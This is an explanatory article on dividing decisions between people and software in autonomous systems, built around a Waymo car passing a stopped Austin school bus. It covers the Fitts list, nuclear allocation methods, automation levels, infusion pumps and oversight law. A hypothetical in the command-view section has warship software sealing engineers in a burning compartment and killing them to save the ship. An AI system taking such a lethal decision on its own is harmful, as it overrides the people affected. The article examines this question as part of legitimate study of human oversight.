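# Dividing decisions between people and software in autonomous systems, and the safety deviations that result

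## A wrong answer about a school bus, and the basic terms

An autonomous system is one that can make decisions without direct human control. Driverless cars are the best-known kind. Others include ships that steer themselves, delivery robots, and infusion pumps that adjust a patient's dose. People still have a part in nearly all of these systems, and they may be on board, in an office several states away, or just happen to be nearby. Designers therefore have to decide which functions a person performs, which the software performs, and which the two share. Engineers call this function allocation. A poor allocation can make a system unsafe even when nothing in it has broken.

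### The incident in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

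A driverless Jaguar run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was coming the other way with nobody inside and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car, still stationary, sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. A vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

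The NTSB released these preliminary findings on 3 March 2026. It has not yet determined a probable cause, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. It had not published a final report by early December 2026, in line with the 12 to 24 months that the safety engineer Philip Koopman forecast in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Investigators are also examining another Austin passing, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It is still not known why the agent answered "No", or how much that answer counted relative to whatever the car's own cameras were registering.

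Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before, for a reason that involved no remote agent. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, traces the earlier passings to a software release of August 2025. Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from blocking public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and as a result a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the morning on East Oltorf Street.

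Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

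Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, pointed out in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, which gives his claim a little support, but one morning is too little data to show how often Waymo cars or human drivers pass school buses. The Waymo car had also been behaving correctly until it received the wrong answer.

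### Requirements, deviations and the operating domain

A function is something the system has to do, such as holding a lane or recognising a stopped bus. Many functions include a decision, which is a choice of one course of action over the others available. The word does not imply a mind. On East Oltorf Street, the decision was whether to stay put or go.

A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, for its risk to be acceptable. For a driverless car in Texas, one such requirement would be to stay stopped while a school bus shows its stop signals. A deviation is a departure from required behaviour, whether the person, the software or the interaction between them caused it. The cars that moved off in autumn 2025 and the one that did so in January deviated from the same requirement. Software alone was at fault in the autumn cases, whereas the January car moved after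 a person supplied incorrect information. A team that tested only the software might never have found this second way for the deviation to occur.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a University of York manual now in version 1.1, defines a hazardous scenario as a combination of an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment, and a decision. In the Austin case, the operating scenario might be that the car is facing a stopped school bus on an undivided road, the state of the environment that the stop arms are out and children are boarding, and the decision that the car proceeds. If the car waited instead, the same situation would not be hazardous. The analysis therefore centres on who or what makes that decision, and with what information.

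The operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a system to work autonomously and have gathered evidence that it does so safely. Hawkins and colleagues point out that, for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, a domain that lists "people" is too coarse. Children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so they need separate entries. For an office robot, "walls" is also too coarse, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent one. Hawkins and colleagues also concede that nobody can list every scenario a busy street will produce. The car in Austin deviated on a dry road, in clear weather and good light, and nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that it was outside its domain.

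Systems do leave their domains, and the person or software that must then make them safe is called the fallback. If the fallback is a person, they must carry out a takeover, in which control passes from the software to them. The takeover is complete only once the person controls the system safely, not when they touch the wheel. If the fallback is software, it must bring the system to a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. What counts as safe depends on the machine. A submersible that has sunk too deep can rise again, as Hawkins and colleagues note, but a car caught in extreme weather cannot change the weather and needs another plan.

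Developers collect all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. If the argument depends on a person, developers also need to estimate how often that person will make mistakes. The usual measure is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails a defined task on one occasion. Reading a school bus's signals from Michigan would be one such task.

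### Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting

Driving consists of several kinds of work, so saying that "the software drives" leaves out a good deal. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as repeating four steps.

First the system senses its surroundings, using instruments to measure their properties, as a barometer measures air pressure. Next it understands, which here means deriving more abstract properties from the measurements. For example, an aircraft can calculate its altitude from air pressure after correcting for temperature and areas of high and low pressure. The measured and derived properties together form a world model, the system's picture of where it is and what is around it. The system then decides on a course of action that serves its purpose. Finally it acts, for example by moving or switching on a light. The action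 changes the surroundings or the system's place in them, the instruments measure the change, and the loop begins again.

An error early in the loop affects the steps after it, so McDermid and colleagues recommend two separate safety analyses. One is for errors in the world model that could lead to a hazardous decision, and the other is for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect.

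The Austin incident fits the first kind of error. The car sensed the scene, stopped, and sent a person one question from the understanding step, whether the object ahead was a school bus with its signals on. If the person's wrong answer entered the world model as fact, the decision to drive on followed naturally. The prompt also combined two questions, so "no" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The autumn 2025 fault is harder to place. It began in the understanding step, when the software wrongly estimated that the car was blocking the bus, but Waymo fixed it in the deciding step. After the update, the software no longer ranked clearing the way above staying still for the bus.

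A person can do any one of the four steps while software does the rest. A nurse who types a patient's weight into an infusion pump does part of the sensing. The agent in Novi did part of the understanding. If a ship's software proposes a change of course and waits for an officer to approve it, the officer makes the decision. If a pump calculates a dose and leaves the nurse to start it, the nurse does the acting. Each arrangement fails in its own way. A mistyped weight can produce a dangerous dose even if the software calculates correctly, and an officer who approves every proposal out of habit adds little to safety, however good the officer's judgement is.

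Not every autonomous system needs such help. The trains of the Docklands Light Railway in London have run autonomously for years with a good safety record, but barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Roads are much less controlled. McDermid and colleagues observe that a person who sets out to drive from York to London has only a loosely defined goal and fills in the details on the way. Autonomy gives that task to a machine, which lacks the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. A remote agent is one way to supply some of that understanding.

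### The roles a person can have

An operator is a person with an assigned task in running or supervising the system, either on board or remotely. A bystander is a person near the system who has no such task. Designers rely on people in at least six roles across these two groups.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Controls the motion directly | A person steering a car from a control room |
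| Supervisor | Watches the software and steps in when necessary | An officer on watch while a ship steers itself |
| Fallback | Takes over when normal operation fails | The person at the wheel of a car that drives itself in traffic jams |
| Remote helper | Gives information or advice from a distance | The agent in Novi |
| Patient or passenger | Receives the service | A hospital patient connected to an infusion pump |
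| Bystander | Happens to be near the system | A child boarding the school bus |

The first four are operators. The difference between remote assistance and remote driving matters a great deal in law and engineering. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a vehicle that goes on driving itself; in remote driving, a distant person directly controls the vehicle's motion. The agent in Austin never steered the car. The bus driver worked the signals on which the Waymo car's behaviour should have depended, but counts as a bystander because he or she had no task in running the car.

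The standard scale for describing how people and software share the driving of road vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the software handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3 the software drives by itself under defined conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person must take over when prompted. At level 4 the software still drives only under defined conditions, but the vehicle must handle its own failures and reach a safe stop without a person taking over. A level 5 vehicle could do the same anywhere a human could drive.

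Waymo describes its system as level 4, and the events in Austin are consistent with that, because nobody took over. The level specifies who must act as fallback but not who supplies the facts, so a level 4 car can still drive past a school bus because someone in Michigan gave it a wrong one-word answer.

### Five problems of handover, and a gap in the guidance

Handing control to a person is often the first remedy that occurs to a designer whose software has reached its limits. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it can be an appropriate one, and name five problems to examine first:

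- Takeover time: the person may need longer to gain safe control than the situation allows.
- Monitoring: people are generally poor at watching a machine that seldom needs them.
- Competence: operators who rarely take control lose the skill to do it well, and the call tends to come in difficult conditions.
- Unsafe override: a person who misreads what the software is doing may intervene and make a safe situation more dangerous.
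- Unclear authority: doubt about who is in charge can lead to mode confusion, a person's false belief about what the software is doing or who is in control.

The Austin incident matches none of these exactly. It comes closest to an unsafe override, since the car was safely stopped until the agent's input set it moving. But the software had requested that input and kept control throughout, so the agent did not take over from software that was behaving well. A team could check for all five problems, conclude that its car never hands control to anyone, and still miss an incident like the one on East Oltorf Street.

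The University of York also maintains a Body of Knowledge, a reference work on assuring the safety of robots and autonomous systems. One of its broader entries, *Human/machine interactions*, asks engineers to identify how interactions between people and a system could lead to deviations from required behaviour. The entry covers operators and anyone else in the system's surroundings, and it mentions that some decisions may go to software while others stay with a human. Its scope therefore includes the agent in Novi, the bus driver and the children. However, the text under "Practical guidance" is "To be determined." Hawkins and colleagues recommend several formal methods of hazard analysis for studying a system outside its operating domain, but engineers using the entry must work out for themselves which methods would catch a wrong answer to a reasonable question.

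## First view: give each function to whoever performs it better

The oldest of the four main views on how to divide decisions is the comparative view, in which the designer gives each function to the person or the software, whichever would perform it better. This view has a solid safety argument, because a safety requirement sets a standard of performance. If a car must start braking within half a second of a child stepping into the road, and most drivers take longer than that to react, a designer who leaves the braking to the driver has designed a car that will usually deviate from the requirement.

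### The Fitts list

The psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a list comparing people with machines in a 1951 report on air navigation and air traffic control. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint all 11 entries in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Six are abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day, including perceiving patterns of light or sound, improvising, reasoning inductively (working out a general rule from particular cases) and exercising judgement. The five on the machines' side include responding quickly, repeating routine tasks and doing many things at once.

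Software has since overturned several of the human entries. Fitts and his colleagues judged people better at storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant fact, but databases and search engines now do this better. Machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning, which was another human entry. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou also cited programs that beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. All five machine entries still stand. Fitts and his colleagues had warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

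The entries matter less today than the rule behind them, which is to automate a function if the machine performs it better and otherwise leave it to a person. The rule is incomplete as a design method. It doesn't determine who should perform a function when both the person and the machine would do it well, or when neither would. It also treats each function separately, although one person may end up with twenty of them.

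### The procedure in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers built the rule into a procedure that deals with these gaps. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) set out a method in small steps for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*. The NRC's *NUREG-0711*, whose third revision dates from 2012, contains the criteria that NRC staff apply to a new plant's design. Together, the two documents describe four stages of work.

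Before deciding whether a person or a computer will perform each function, designers derive the functions by breaking down a goal, such as keeping the plant safe. Safety requires removing heat from the reactor. One process for doing so is "feed and bleed", which means pumping in fresh coolant while releasing hot coolant. That process needs a pressure relief system, which needs a relief valve. For each high-level function, designers also record which conditions call for it and which readings would show that it is available, running, achieving its purpose and ready to stop.

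Then they screen out the functions that leave no real choice. Pulliam and colleagues ask whether automation is mandatory and, if so, whether it is feasible, then ask the same two questions about human control. The answers sometimes follow from regulations or physics. The 1983 method includes checklists of conditions hostile to people, such as radiation, cold and noise, and of the limits of human strength and reaction time. In an NRC example, an action must follow within seconds of a pump stopping. It should probably be automatic, because operators are unlikely to notice the stoppage and respond that fast.

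The team compares people and machines only on the remaining functions. Pulliam and colleagues rate the person and the machine separately, because machines don't necessarily do well at tasks that people do badly. Both can sort objects by size at low speed, for instance, and neither is well suited to weighing many competing values. The team plots each function on a chart, with the person's expected performance on one axis and the machine's on the other. If only one performs acceptably, it gets the function. If neither does, the team should redesign the function or include it only as a last resort. Piloting an aircraft would have been such a function in the early days of flying. If both are acceptable, the function goes to whichever is substantially better. If the difference is small, the team can decide based on cost, staff preference or experience with earlier designs.

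The ratings have to measure how well the person and the software would each perform the function under the conditions in which they will work. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, the person available to read the school bus's signals was an agent in Michigan who depended on what the car transmitted. The human rating should therefore be for that agent, not for a driver at the kerb.

Finally, designers check the job they have created. Each allocation may be reasonable by itself and still interfere with the others, so NRC reviewers look at the person's whole role, including the duty to monitor automatic functions, detect failures and take manual control. Pulliam and colleagues apply six tests, on matters such as training, cost, job satisfaction and whether the operator has enough information to follow the plant's state. A function that fails any of them goes back for redesign. Their method also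 lets designers give a person tasks that a machine could do, purely to keep that person occupied, interested or informed.

The comparison is the weakest part. The chart's axes have no numbers because, as Pulliam and colleagues explain, almost no measurements existed for mental tasks such as diagnosing a fault, which make up most of an operator's work. A team of experts therefore places each function on the chart by judgement. The method makes the judgement orderly and leaves a record of it, but two competent teams could still disagree about who performs better.

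The measurements have improved only slowly. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all NRC staff, traced the main technical basis of NUREG-0711's allocation guidance to a literature review published in 1983. They then searched for better methods published since. Of the 123 sources they kept, 39 per cent described purely qualitative approaches and 24 per cent quantitative ones, and the quantitative ones were not significantly newer. They left out research on driving because they considered it too unlike running a reactor, so their results apply to cars only by analogy. Cummings (2014) had already concluded in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that engineers had made little progress on dividing roles in more than 60 years.

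Newer reactors raise a further difficulty, because some functions go to neither a person nor a machine. Dickerson and colleagues describe what happens when a tube ruptures in a steam generator. The reactor should shut down automatically, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the fuel by moving water over it, and nobody has to control the flow. A chart with one axis for people and one for machines has no place for natural circulation.

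### Ten levels and four stages

In practice people and software share most functions, and designers need a way to describe how. The NRC distinguishes five arrangements, from manual control to full automation. A more detailed scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has become the standard reference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, use a version that runs roughly as follows:

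1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
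10. It decides and acts alone, and the person has no say.

Dickerson and colleagues found overwhelming support in the literature for the middle of this scale, around levels 5 and 6. If the person is distracted, a level 5 system does nothing, because it needs approval to act, while a level 6 system goes ahead with the action. The better choice depends on whether doing nothing is safe. It is safe for a car stopped in front of a school bus, which favours level 5, but not for an aircraft about to hit a mountain, which favours level 6.

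A single level of automation is still a coarse description, because a system can gather data automatically and leave the choice of action entirely to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide a function into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. These stages correspond closely to the sensing, understanding, deciding and acting that McDermid and colleagues describe.

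The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and evaluates the result in two rounds. The primary criteria concern the person's performance: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (relying on the automation without checking it) and loss of skill. After adjusting the levels, the designer applies secondary criteria, which include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore first consider how well the person will perform once the machine is in place, whereas a designer using the Fitts list asks how well the machine performs.

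### An infusion pump with two allocations

For example, a pump in an intensive care unit may deliver a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure. The safety requirement is to keep the pressure within a range that a doctor has set. Two designs could use the same sensor and calculations and differ only in the last two stages.

| Stage | Advisory pump | Self-adjusting pump |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | A sensor connected to an artery measures the pressure continuously | The same |
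| Analyse it | Software estimates the trend and the likely effect of a new dose rate | The same |
| Select a decision | Software suggests one rate and the nurse decides (level 4) | Software selects the rate and then informs the nurse (level 7) |
| Carry it out | The nurse keys in the rate | The pump changes its own rate |

With the advisory pump, the main risks are delay and slips. The patient's pressure can fall while the nurse is busy at another bed, and a nurse who keys in 5.0 instead of 0.5 gives ten times the intended dose. The self-adjusting pump removes both risks because it responds within seconds and nobody has to type anything.

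It also makes a faulty measurement more dangerous. If the sensor slips 10 centimetres below the level of the patient's heart, it reads about 7 millimetres of mercury too high. The self-adjusting pump then reduces the dose for a patient who still needs the drug. The advisory pump would suggest the same wrong rate, but a nurse at the bedside might see that the sensor had slipped.

A less obvious risk arises if the patient starts to bleed internally. The self-adjusting pump keeps raising the dose and the pressure stays normal, so a nurse who glances at the reading sees nothing wrong. Pulliam and colleagues describe almost the same failure in a reactor. During a small leak, an automatic controller keeps the coolant level steady by drawing on reserves, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator first responds by calling for more coolant from reserves that have already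 run out.

On the primary criteria, the advisory pump gives the nurse more work but keeps the nurse aware of every change in dose. The nurse can still become complacent and accept suggestions without thinking. The self-adjusting pump reduces the workload, but it also somewhat reduces the nurse's awareness and, over time, skill. The secondary criteria include how often the sensor misreads and how much harm a few minutes on the wrong dose would do. If a patient's blood pressure can collapse within a minute, speed probably matters most. A designer could also let the pump make small changes alone and require approval for large ones. The bleeding patient's rising dose would then soon need approval, which would bring the nurse to the bed.

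### Jordan's objection

This analysis did not depend on whether nurses or pumps control blood pressure better. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that such comparisons are misconceived. He accepted the facts in every version of the Fitts list but objected to comparing people with machines. To compare them, an engineer has to describe both in the same terms, and those terms will suit machines. Once a task is described precisely in those terms, an engineer can generally build a machine that does it more efficiently than a person, so comparing the two tends to lead to the person's removal. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible.

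Fitts saw the same difficulty. He wrote in 1962 that if engineers could not build a machine to match a person at some function, this showed only that psychologists did not yet understand how the person did it. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credited people with abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody could describe mechanically. But they also observe that machine learning has since given computers a form of inductive reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with their reply.

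An example with invented figures supports part of Jordan's argument. Suppose the pump's software fails to reject 1 false reading in 1,000, and a nurse fails to reject 1 in 10. The nurse fails a hundred times as often, so a designer who only compared their failure rates would give the checking to the software alone. Yet if the two fail independently, only 1 false reading in 10,000 gets past both. But a nurse who looks only at the false number on the screen will usually be wrong whenever the software is, and will add very little. A designer therefore needs to know how each fails as well as how often. The NRC partly accepts this argument, noting that many control functions require people and automation to have overlapping responsibilities.

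Complementarity also has a practical weakness, since an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to automate a particular function. This is De Winter and Dodou's best point. The pump's designer still has to decide whether a person or the software changes the rate. Jordan's argument improves the comparison by adding a question about shared failures, but does not replace the comparison.

### What remains for the person

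Another objection is that if designers automate everything that software does better, the operator gets whatever is left, which may be a few rare and difficult tasks with long periods of watching in between. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of her "ironies of automation" in 1983. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues had already urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and they wanted operators to have active roles.

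The nuclear engineers' answer, to check the job as a whole, is reasonable, but it can conflict with the earlier comparison between people and software. A designer who gives an operator a task that software does better, so that the operator stays alert, accepts worse everyday performance in return for better performance in an emergency. Neither Pulliam and colleagues nor the NRC offers a formula for weighing one against the other. Training can sometimes avoid the trade-off. Dickerson and colleagues give the example of American airport baggage screeners, who periodically see training images among the real ones so that they stay able to spot very rare threats.

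Critics also object that the list assigns each function permanently. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, point out that designers traditionally allocated functions in settings such as factory floors, where the user can start and stop a task and a slow transfer of control does no harm. A driver cannot start and stop the task in this way, and a slow transfer can be harmful. One response is to let the allocation change during operation. In an assembly experiment that Dickerson and colleagues describe, a robot took on more tasks when its human partner slowed down or made too many errors, and gave them back when the partner's performance improved. Every paper in their review that discussed keeping people engaged favoured changing allocations over fixed ones. However, when allocations change, a person can no longer learn who does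 what and rely on it staying the same.

### Why the list persists

Fitts lost confidence in the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Yet a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. De Winter and Dodou explain this by judging the list as a scientific theory on six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and fit with observed practice. They think it does well on all six. Anyone can understand it, it gives a definite answer, and it matches what engineers have done, which is to automate routine work and leave planning and diagnosis to people.

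De Winter and Dodou say that such a theory is meant to explain allocations that engineers have already made, not to guide design. This limits the defence, because a theory can predict very well what engineers will automate without showing that the resulting systems are safe.

Some work that never mentions Fitts also relies on this comparison. Nearly all the papers in the NRC staff's review that discussed keeping people engaged favour leaving decisions to people, and letting only a person decide where the risk is high. Dickerson and colleagues attribute this agreement to a belief that software cannot yet exercise judgement and expertise. The 1951 list also put judgement on the human side, along with inductive reasoning and the recall of stored facts. Designers who leave a decision to a person for this reason alone would have to give it to software as soon as software judged better.

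## Second view: keep a person in command of safety-critical decisions

People who hold the command view want a person in command of any decision that someone's safety depends on. Two of their three reasons would still apply even if software judged better than people on average.

### Context, answerability, and life and death

The argument that does depend on ability is that people can make sense of situations the designers never foresaw. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that soldiers work out which it is from context and behaviour, whereas software only compares its sensor readings with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less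 ambiguity.

Ramos's own experience complicates the argument. In August 2009, he was twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was near. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had full authority and excellent equipment but still misread the scene, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped.

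The story better supports another reason for keeping a person in command, which is that a person can answer for a decision. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. A court or a bereaved family can demand an explanation from a person, and a court can punish that person. Nobody can usefully punish a targeting program, although a court can punish the company that sold it.

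The remaining reason is that a machine should not decide whether someone lives or dies. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes a hypothetical warship on which software detects a fire near a leaking fuel valve. The software estimates that the engineers in the compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape in time, so it seals them in and removes the oxygen, which kills them and saves the ship.

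A chief engineer might have done the same. According to Heyns's argument, the deaths would still be worse if software made the decision, because nobody who understood what it is to die had weighed the engineers' lives. The argument is weaker for driverless cars, because nobody builds them to choose victims. Rejecting safer driving software for this reason would lead to more deaths, which the designer would have to explain to the families.

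### Billings and the pilot

Aviation produced the best-known engineering version of the command view. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) starts from the premise that the pilot bears final responsibility for a flight's safety and concludes that the pilot must be in command. The other principles follow from this one. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, which requires knowing what the automation is doing. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably, because nobody can spot a fault without knowing what normal behavior looks like. The automation should also monitor the pilot, since pilots fail too, and each should have information about the other's intent.

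The self-adjusting infusion pump that masks a patient's internal bleeding breaks this chain early, because the nurse takes no part in changing the dose. Billings's principles would still allow the pump if it showed the nurse that the dose was rising and how high the dose would go.

### Meaningful human control

Unlike a piloted aircraft, many autonomous systems have nobody at the controls. In 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons began to call for "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it by two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

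Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

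The Waymo car that drove past a school bus in Austin failed the tracking condition. The stop arms were still out when it moved, and children might still have crossed, so it still had reason to wait. Whether the tracing condition was met is harder to judge. The remote agent in Michigan may not have known what a "No" would cause the car to do, but a manager who approved the procedure for asking such questions probably did, and tracing requires only one such person.

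Neither condition requires anyone to approve an action as it happens, so a driverless car with no remote help could satisfy both. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not help to satisfy either one. The conditions improve on counting the people in the process. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set no thresholds, so a regulator would still have to decide how many of the relevant reasons a car must track, and how well the answerable person must understand software that nobody can fully explain.

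### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned part of the command view into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

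The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

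These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them. The law firm Cooley reports that it took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. For AI built into products that EU safety law regulates, it is 2 August 2028. A self-adjusting infusion pump would probably fall under the later date.

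Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, ships and aircraft because they have their own approval rules, although the EU can write similar requirements into those rules. The Act does not cover military systems.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on human judgement in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive also requires a human-machine interface that trained operators can readily understand.

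Judgement here means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. It does not mean steering the weapon or approving each shot. The defence publication War on the Rocks reports that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and that people exercise this judgement before the weapon is deployed.

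A department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the policy more strongly, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". If that means approving each attack, the 2023 text does not require it. Legal commentators also disagree about what the directive requires. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, published at West Point, reads it as requiring commanders and operators to retain the ability to understand, intervene in and override a system. A missile that chooses its target after losing its radio link could meet the standard that War on the Rocks describes, but it would not meet the one in *Human Responsibility Retained*.

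The directive's wording may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department until 3 September to update it and ordered a review every year after that. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgement. The draft also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

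Governments have agreed on little beyond the general principle. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported on 20 November that the US treasury secretary had announced an understanding with China on that principle. The next day, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to open a path towards regulating autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most states there favoured a binding agreement, but the conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate one, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

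### What real command needs

A person who clicks "approve" without looking is still involved in the decision, so a promise of human involvement rules out very little. A stricter standard can be based on how an approval could make anyone safer. Suppose a ship's software proposes a turn and waits for the officer on watch to approve it. The officer adds safety only by refusing turns that are wrong, and needs five things to do so reliably.

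A person in command needs, among other things, information that reveals the software's mistakes. Some of it has to come from outside the software, through a window, a lookout or another sensor. A nurse who sees only a pump's own false reading, for example, can't tell from that reading that it is wrong.

The officer also needs time to notice the proposal, understand the situation, choose, and have the choice take effect. If the ship must start turning within 20 seconds and the officer needs 40 to understand what is happening, the officer can approve the turn in time only by doing so before understanding the situation. Frequent proposals cause the same problem. An officer who receives 60 an hour has an average of one minute for each, even when doing nothing else on the watch.

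Operators' competence is hard to maintain. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, describe warship operators who must take control at short notice, for example after battle damage. They may be out of practice, may not have followed the events leading up to the emergency, and may have the task only as a secondary duty. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid this arrangement on warships if they can, even when the software handles everything within its limits.

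Authority means that the officer's refusal stops the turn. An officer who must justify every refusal in writing, but never an approval, has little authority in practice.

Finally, the officer needs a usable alternative to approving the turn. Refusing it does not help if the ship then carries on towards a rock. The stop function in Article 14 has the same problem on a pump that is maintaining a patient's blood pressure, because stopping the drug suddenly can kill the patient. The designer has to provide a safer option, such as keeping the drug at its current rate while the nurse calls a doctor.

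If any of these is missing, approval adds little when it matters. Articles 14 and 26 cover information, competence, authority and the means to refuse. They do not mention time, though a court could interpret the word "effectively" to require it.

### Responsibility without authority

In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article on air traffic management, Dekker recalls Billings saying that people will ultimately hold the human controller responsible, and that this is fair only if the controller has full authority.

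A person can remain responsible for an outcome that software produces, without anyone intending this. Engineers let software produce the outcome, perhaps because it reacts faster, while rules written for older equipment still name a person as responsible.

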